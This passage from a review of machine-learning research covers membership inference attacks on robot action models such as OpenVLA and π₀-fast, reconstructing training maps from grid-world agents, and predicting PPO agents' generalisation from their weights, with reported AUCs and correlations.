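If the recorded action is (0.5, 0.2) and the model produces (0.4, 0.2), the score is −0.1. A score closer to zero suggests that the moment was in the training data. Peng and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen example not used in training. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

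Using single moments, the attack had an average AUC of 0.92 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on π₀-fast. Averaging the scores over a whole demonstration raised OpenVLA's AUC to almost exactly 1. For OpenVLA, the attacker did not need the recorded actions, because the model moved more smoothly on demonstrations it had trained on. Smoothness alone gave an AUC of 0.999 for whole demonstrations on OpenVLA, but only about 0.55 to 0.66 on π₀-fast.

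On one dataset, the attack's AUC against OpenVLA was 0.505 before the additional training, which is close to chance and makes an accidental difference between the halves unlikely. The AUC rose to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The share of tasks the robot completed also rose, from 60% after 1,000 steps to around 70% later, so an attack can succeed even when memorisation does no visible harm.

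OpenVLA represents each real-valued movement as one of a fixed number of bins, and Peng and colleagues varied that number. Using more bins weakened one sign of memorisation but barely affected another. Going from 64 to 512 bins lowered the AUC of an attack based on the bins' probabilities from 0.91 to 0.76, while the AUC of an attack that compares the final movements stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

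These results show that models can store individual examples even when the data consist of real-valued movements and detailed camera images. However, the models learned by copying demonstrations, so the results don't show that maximising reward leads to the same memorisation. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning. It tries to determine whether training included a particular prompt from changes in the model's reward and behaviour.

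### Maps, physics and trajectories

The results for grids and robots can't be ranked by their percentages, because the number of possible answers differs so much. Without the design rules, there are about 560 trillion ways to fill 49 squares with walls and free space. The attacker in Hopper chooses from six configurations, and membership inference has only two possible answers. Labelling 96% of the squares correctly therefore reconstructs much more detail than choosing the right robot 81% of the time.

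This difference comes largely from the questions researchers asked. An attacker could also search for the exact mass and friction that best explain a robot's policy. The result would be a few real numbers with some error, instead of a map with a few wrong squares.

Membership in the training data is harder to define in a small grid. Two agents that start on the same square may take exactly the same route to the goal, so a trajectory left out of training can be identical to one that was included, and no attack could tell them apart. In a continuous task, two trajectories almost never match exactly, so each has a more distinctive pattern for an attacker to look for.

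### Predicting generalisation from the weights

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of generalisation in an agent's weights. They trained many PPO agents, measured each one's average reward on new levels, and then trained a second network to predict that reward from the weights.

In SimpleCrossing, a Minigrid maze where the agent has to find the openings in the walls, each agent trained on a single level for two million steps and then played 1,000 new ones. In CoinRun, 3,000 agents each trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and then played 500 new ones. All the agents used small, fully connected networks.

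Moulin and colleagues compared two predictors. One was a convolutional network that treated the weights like pixels in an image. The other was a dense network that received only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance, minimum and maximum of its weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rewards, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Predictor | SimpleCrossing | CoinRun |
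|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Dense network, summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.941 accounts for about 89% of the variation between agents, while 0.568 accounts for only 32%. The CoinRun agents trained on more levels but for far fewer steps, so the type of game may not be the main reason for the difference.

The predictor estimates reward on new levels, not the generalisation gap. An agent that has barely learned to play and an agent that has memorised its training level can both score badly on new levels, so a low predicted reward does not distinguish them. SimpleCrossing also has relatively few possible layouts. Moulin and colleagues added random noise to the observations to ensure the test levels were new, but a familiar layout with noise is an easier test than an unfamiliar one.

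They also added the predicted reward to PPO's training objective, so that training favoured weights that looked likely to generalise. In both environments, the modified version did better on new levels than ordinary PPO, averaged over 30 agents. However, each environment needed its own predictor, and training a predictor requires many agents whose rewards on held-out levels are already known.
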